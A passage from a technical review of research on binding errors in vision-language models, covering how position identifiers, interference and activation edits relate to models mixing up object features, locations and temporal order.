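For questions about time, the difference peaked in the middle to late layers and then shrank. The peak was much lower for questions such as "Is this video filmed indoors or outdoors?" Adding the peak difference back in later layers raised average accuracy on one benchmark by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Subtracting it in Qwen2.5-VL lowered accuracy on questions about the order of events by 27.4 points, while accuracy on questions about an action's type or speed stayed within a point of the baseline.

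However, the control questions have the same answer in both directions, whereas the questions about time do not. Some of the difference may therefore encode "yes" versus "no" rather than order, so its decline does not necessarily mean that the model has lost information about temporal order.

### People who speak twice and objects that move

In the animal clips, each speaker talks once and stays in one place, so either its turn or its place is enough to identify it. If someone speaks twice, the model must recognise that both turns belong to the same person. *Voices as Handles* (2026) addresses this by giving a text model a vector computed from each speaker's voice, which the model can reuse across utterances and sessions. The designers supply this identifier, and it depends on how the voice sounds rather than when it occurs.

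Place has a similar limit as an identifier. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, tested video models on shell games, in which someone hides an object under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. Open models from eight families stayed near chance. In one example, a lime starts under the middle mug, and Qwen3-VL-8B answers that it is still in the middle after the shuffle. "Middle" identified the right mug at the start, but the model had to update the mug's place with every move. Yang and colleagues instead use a tracking program to follow each cup and draw a number on it, so the model has to identify the right cup only once, when the evidence is visible.

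## How far faulty identifiers explain binding errors

If a model links features through position IDs, it should make binding errors when those IDs are wrong or hard to tell apart. A difficult scene could cause both weak IDs and errors, so finding weak IDs in scenes that models describe badly is not enough to confirm this. Researchers have therefore also tried to correct the location signal and counted how many errors disappeared.

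### The error pattern in 2024

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In one task, the models had to decide whether an image contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. They made no mistakes when the target was a green circle among red circles. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell substantially with more. The number of objects alone therefore does not explain the errors. A model can find the green circle by colour alone, but it has to match letters to their colours to find the green L.

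The models also had to describe every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. For each scene, Campbell and colleagues counted the feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets. The error score counts every difference between the description and the scene, so it includes missing objects as well as binding errors.

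In a counting task, accuracy was high for up to five objects and dropped sharply with six or more. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. A model cannot give an object the wrong colour if every object has the same one, so mistakes in counting identical objects are not binding errors in the sense used here. They could still involve position IDs, because only location distinguishes identical objects.

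Campbell and colleagues attribute these results to interference between objects that share codes for colour and shape. People make similar mistakes when they see a scene too briefly to attend to each object in turn. Separating the objects helped the models. When the experimenters split a six-object puzzle across three images, GPT-4v's accuracy in listing all the features rose from 85 to 100 percent. The model still received all six objects, but the separate images may also have shown each one in more detail.

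### Error rates in 2026

In June 2026, Huang and colleagues wrote that models still do noticeably worse when objects are cluttered or share features, but the studies they cite date from 2023 to 2025. Newer measurements vary widely between models. Cui and colleagues asked models about the relation between two objects in COCO photographs and about the object on a given side in their What'sUp composites. For two-option questions, they also reversed the options and required a correct answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25 percent.

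| Model | COCO, two options | What'sUp, two options | What'sUp, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.7% | 79% | 62% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.0% | 82% | 66% |
| Pixtral-12B | 90.0% | 97% | 44% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.1% | – | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.6% | 99.5% | 88% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model in the comparison, made almost no mistakes when given two options but got 12 percent of the open questions wrong. Some of the errors on open questions may be naming errors, since the model had to name the object in a single token. Mistakes on the COCO questions are not always binding errors either, because a model biased toward the first option fails this test regardless of what information it encodes about the two locations.

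In tests that Assouel and colleagues published in 2026, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly described a missing object in 90 percent of scenes with distinct objects, but in only 51 percent of scenes where objects shared features. Neither group tested the large commercial models of 2026, so these figures do not show how often the strongest current models make binding errors.

### Position IDs in low-entropy scenes

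Assouel and colleagues compared the position IDs in low-entropy and high-entropy scenes, each with nine objects on the same grid. The low-entropy scenes contain every combination of three colours and three shapes, so each object shares its colour with two others and its shape with two others, which makes 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 feature triplets. In the high-entropy scenes, each object has its own colour and shape, so there are no feature triplets.

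The task is again to describe the one object that the prompt leaves out. Low-entropy scenes contain every combination, so a model could in principle work out the answer from the text alone. Yet the models were less accurate on these scenes.

In the similarity analysis, activations correlated less with the correct position in low-entropy scenes, both at the words for objects already described and at the last token. This does not necessarily mean that individual IDs were faint. If the model confidently selected the wrong object, the activation would clearly encode that object's position but correlate less with the correct one.

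Weaker position information also went with lower accuracy on photographs. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive slots instead of ordinary image tokens. A slot is a vector meant to summarise one object, and Assouel and colleagues had suggested that such architectures might improve binding. On questions about spatial relations, the correlation between the language model's activations and the object's position peaked at about 0.25 with ordinary image tokens but stayed below 0.13 with slots.

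The slot models also scored lower on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Three versions scored between 56.5 and 56.8 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for the same language model with ordinary tokens. But slots also lose information about what an object is, so the weaker position signal may not be the cause.

### Why similar or crowded objects might weaken the IDs

Assouel and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that it is unclear why position IDs are weaker in low-entropy scenes. A plausible reason is that the model has to find an object by its features before it can retrieve its position. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that attention goes to objects that share a feature with the target, which could mix those objects' positions into the retrieved ID.

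A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an attention head looks for a red square and gives each object 2 points for every matching feature. The red square scores 4, a red circle scores 2 and a blue circle scores 0. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so the red square receives the following share:

| Number of objects | Every object distinct | Every combination of shared features |
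|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 78% |
| 9 | 87% | 62% |

If the head copies location in proportion to attention, in the worst case 38 percent of what it copies comes from other objects. The heads that select the missing object would then receive blurred IDs. The scores are invented, but the example shows how both crowding and shared features could blur the IDs, even if the image tokens encode every location perfectly.

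Crowding could also weaken IDs, because objects that are closer together would have more similar location codes. That cannot explain the difference between the low-entropy and high-entropy scenes, since both use the same grid. The vision encoder might also contribute. Singal's probe wrongly joined patches of two objects more often when the objects belonged to the same category, so similar objects may be harder to separate even before they reach the language model.

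### Repairing IDs with high-entropy scenes

To test whether weak IDs cause errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced them with clearer ones. They took the outputs of the ID selection heads, which compute the missing object's place, from high-entropy trials that the model had answered correctly, and averaged them for each place in the grid. In low-entropy trials, they then replaced the same heads' outputs with the average for the missing object's place.

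The share of the accuracy gap that this closes is

share closed = (accuracy after repair − low-entropy accuracy) / (high-entropy accuracy − low-entropy accuracy)

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this is (62.3 − 51.2) / (89.9 − 51.2) = 11.1 / 38.7, or 29 percent. The last column below instead divides the gain by all the errors the model made in low-entropy scenes. The Qwen2-VL-7B results come from the preprint, in which Assouel and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream vector at the last token in layer 18.

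| Model | High entropy | Low entropy | After repair | Gap closed | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% | 27% |

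The repair helped every model, but it closed only about a tenth of the gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B and at most about half in any model. Assouel and colleagues suggest that it worked poorly in LLaVA-1.5-7B because that model's IDs are imprecise even in high-entropy scenes. The Qwen2-VL-7B scores have an uncertainty of 1 to 2 points, so the share of the gap closed in that model is approximate, especially with nine objects, where the gap is only 10 points.

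These percentages do not measure how many errors faulty IDs cause, and they could overstate that number because the repair gives the model the location of the correct answer. Suppose the original IDs were perfectly clear, but the model lost track of which objects the prompt had already described. Inserting the missing object's place would correct that mistake too. A useful control would insert averages from successful low-entropy trials. If these worked equally well, the benefit would come from supplying the correct place rather than a clearer code for it. Assouel and colleagues do not report this control, or one with random vectors.

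The percentages could also be too low. The repair changes only some heads, or only one layer in the preprint, so other components may still pass on the faulty ID. It also leaves the image tokens unchanged. If their keys do not distinguish neighbouring objects well, attention may retrieve the wrong colour even when the ID points to the right place.

Part of the gap between high-entropy and low-entropy scenes might also be unrelated to IDs. In a high-entropy scene, a model that has retrieved "red" can find the shape by looking for the only red object, but a low-entropy scene has three red objects. Low-entropy scenes might therefore be harder even with perfect position IDs.

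### Wrong spatial IDs in LLaVA and Llama

Kang and colleagues looked for the stage at which models go wrong on questions about left and right. They chose LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B because these made the most mistakes on COCO-Spatial. For each question, they read the two objects' horizontal locations from the spatial IDs on the object words and compared the difference between those locations with the true difference.

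Suppose the dog is two columns to the right of the cat, but the spatial IDs put it one column to the left. The true difference is 2 and the model's is −1, so the deviation is −3. In both models, the deviations were more negative for wrong answers than for correct ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that the later layers used the spatial IDs correctly but received wrong ones. However, the comparison is between two distributions, so it does not show what share of the mistakes involved a wrong ID.

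To find out where the wrong IDs came from, they blurred parts of the photograph and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell:

sensitivity = fall after blurring the object − largest fall after blurring another region

If blurring the dog lowers the probability by 0.30 and the largest drop from blurring any other region is 0.10, the sensitivity is 0.20. A negative value means that blurring some other region lowered the probability more than blurring the dog did.

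In LLaVA, sensitivity was lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Kang and colleagues infer that LLaVA's vision encoder had failed to detect the object. They found no such difference in Llama, so they suspect that its encoder detects the object but its language model fails to attach the object's location to the word properly.

The evidence for these different diagnoses is weak. LLaVA's language model might attend to the wrong region even if the encoder has represented the dog correctly, and blurring that region would then have the same effect. When the model is wrong, the correct answer also starts with a low probability, so it has less room to fall. Llama showed no difference, which could have many causes. Kang and colleagues call the conclusions preliminary and do not attribute all of a model's failures to one component.

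### Strengthening order information in photographs

Cui and colleagues tried to correct errors on COCO photographs by changing the image tokens before they reach the language model. They used the directions that their probes had learned for the order of objects and added them to every image token:

new token = old token + α · probe direction

The strength α ranged from 1 to 15. The edit requires no information about where the objects are, unlike the repair by Assouel and colleagues. It corrected 40 percent of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10 and 13 percent for random directions.

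These figures use the best strength for each image, which the experimenters could identify only because they knew the correct answer, so Cui and colleagues describe them as an upper bound. They also tried a single strength for all images, and then chose the strength using about 70 percent of the failures and tested it on the rest. The last row below combines their separate results for horizontal and vertical questions.

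| Choice of strength | Gemma, order | Gemma, random | Qwen, order | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each image | 40.2% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 13.1% |
| One strength, tested on the same failures | 26.8% | 7.7% | 42.6% | 13.1% |
| One strength per question type, tested on other failures | 24.2% | 11.3% | 34.6% | 17.3% |

With the stricter test, order directions corrected about twice as many failures as random directions, rather than four times as many. The test sets were small, with 62 failures for Gemma and 52 for Qwen. On horizontal questions in Gemma, order directions corrected 9 of 41 failures and random directions corrected 7. The edit worked better on the What'sUp composites, where the held-out correction rates in Gemma were 58 percent for order directions and 13 percent for random directions. In Qwen, they were 45 percent and zero.

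In their main experiment, Cui and colleagues also retested only the wrong answers and assumed the others would stay correct. When they repeated every question at a strength of 6, Qwen lost 6.4 percent of its previously correct answers and Gemma lost 18.5 percent. Qwen's overall accuracy still rose from 60.0 to 70.9 percent. Gemma's rose only from 52.7 to 53.6 percent, so the edit introduced almost as many errors as it removed.

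At the same strength, the edit also lowered accuracy on seven benchmarks that do not test spatial reasoning by up to 5 points, although Gemma improved slightly on one of them. At a strength of 3, no benchmark fell by more than 2 points, and the edit kept about three quarters of its effect on the COCO failures. At a strength of 13, Qwen's accuracy on GQA fell by 16 points.

It is unclear how the edit helps. The formula adds the same vector to every token, so it does not directly increase the difference between left and right. If two tokens have the values −1 and 1 along a direction, adding 3 gives 2 and 4, and the difference is still 2. Later layers are nonlinear, so the shift may make order easier for them to use. The edit could also correct a general preference for one answer. In a further test of "on" and "under", 53 of Gemma's 55 failures came when the correct answer was "on", so an edit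 that favoured that answer would look successful.

The same uncertainty affects a test in which Cui and colleagues used directions learned from horizontal arrangements to correct Qwen's answers about above and below. These corrected 33 percent of failures, almost as many as directions learned from vertical arrangements (35 percent). Cui and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same code for "first" and "second" on both axes. But the left-right probe labelled only 60 percent of the vertically arranged objects correctly, so the corrections may have had little to do with identifying the objects' order.

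### Errors after the model has located the objects

Some mistakes happen even though the model has the right locations. Cui and colleagues prompted the same two models to reason step by step before answering. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0 to 75.2 percent, but Gemma's fell from 52.7 to 46.4 percent. Gemma often described the layout correctly in its reasoning, then gave the answer for the wrong object. In one case, it stated that a giraffe was above a bird and answered "above", although the question was about the bird's position. Here the model failed to assign the objects their roles. Song and colleagues found that models represent these roles separately from location.

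Irrelevant objects can also interfere. Dev and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except the objects named in the question. Accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, rose from 80.5 to 81.7 percent in LLaVA-1.5 and from 78.7 to 81.9 percent in Qwen2.5-VL. On CV-Bench, which includes spatial questions, both models gained about 1 point.

Dev and colleagues then tested whether the interference arises in the encoder or the language model. They encoded the original and the blacked-out photographs separately and combined the resulting tokens. In one version, they took the tokens of the relevant objects from the original photograph and the background tokens from the blacked-out one. The encoder had processed the relevant objects with all the clutter present, but the language model did not receive the clutter. Qwen2.5-VL scored 81.5 percent on POPE, nearly as much as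 with the fully blacked-out photograph. With the reverse combination, it scored 79.1 percent. They conclude that the interference arises mainly in the language model.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret. An object detector chose which regions to keep, so when the object in a POPE question was absent, the photograph may have been almost all black, which would give away the answer. Also, claiming that an absent object is present is not a binding error. The gains on CV-Bench, which is more relevant, were small. This suggests that irrelevant objects explain only a few of these models' mistakes on ordinary photographs, though the effect could be larger in scenes full of similar objects.

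Interference in the language model is also compatible with faulty position IDs. Irrelevant objects might distract attention while the model is retrieving an ID, or later, when it has the right ID and is retrieving a colour. Dev and colleagues did not measure position IDs in this experiment, so the results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Whether faulty identifiers are the main cause

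There is good evidence that weak or wrong identifiers accompany errors. Assouel and colleagues found weaker position information for scenes that models describe less accurately, and Kang and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to occur with wrong spatial IDs. The two groups used different tasks and measured location on different tokens, so the association probably does not depend on one method.

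Experiments also support the claim that correcting location information removes some errors. The evidence is strongest for synthetic scenes, where the correction improved all five models that Assouel and colleagues tested. Cui and colleagues' results on photographs also support the claim, but the net benefit in Gemma was close to zero, and the edit may not work by making order clearer. Drawn symbols and pointing improve accuracy too, but they change how a model goes through the image and writes its answer, so they do not isolate the role of identifiers.

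The evidence does not establish that faulty identifiers are the main cause of binding errors. Assouel and colleagues state in their ICLR paper that binding failures "can be directly traced to failures in these symbolic mechanisms". In their preprint, they call degraded position IDs "a key factor", which fits the results better because between 55 and 94 percent of the low-entropy errors remained after the repairs. Some of these errors may come from identifiers that the repair did not reach, and others from the model retrieving the wrong features at the right place.

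To estimate more precisely what share of binding errors faulty IDs cause, researchers could repair the IDs on the prompt's words, the ID at the last token and the keys of the image tokens, first separately and then together. Errors that remained after the combined repair would be more likely to have another cause. As a further check, they could insert the ID of a wrong place. If the model then reliably named the object at that place, even in low-entropy scenes, feature retrieval would be working and the remaining errors would have to arise before that step.
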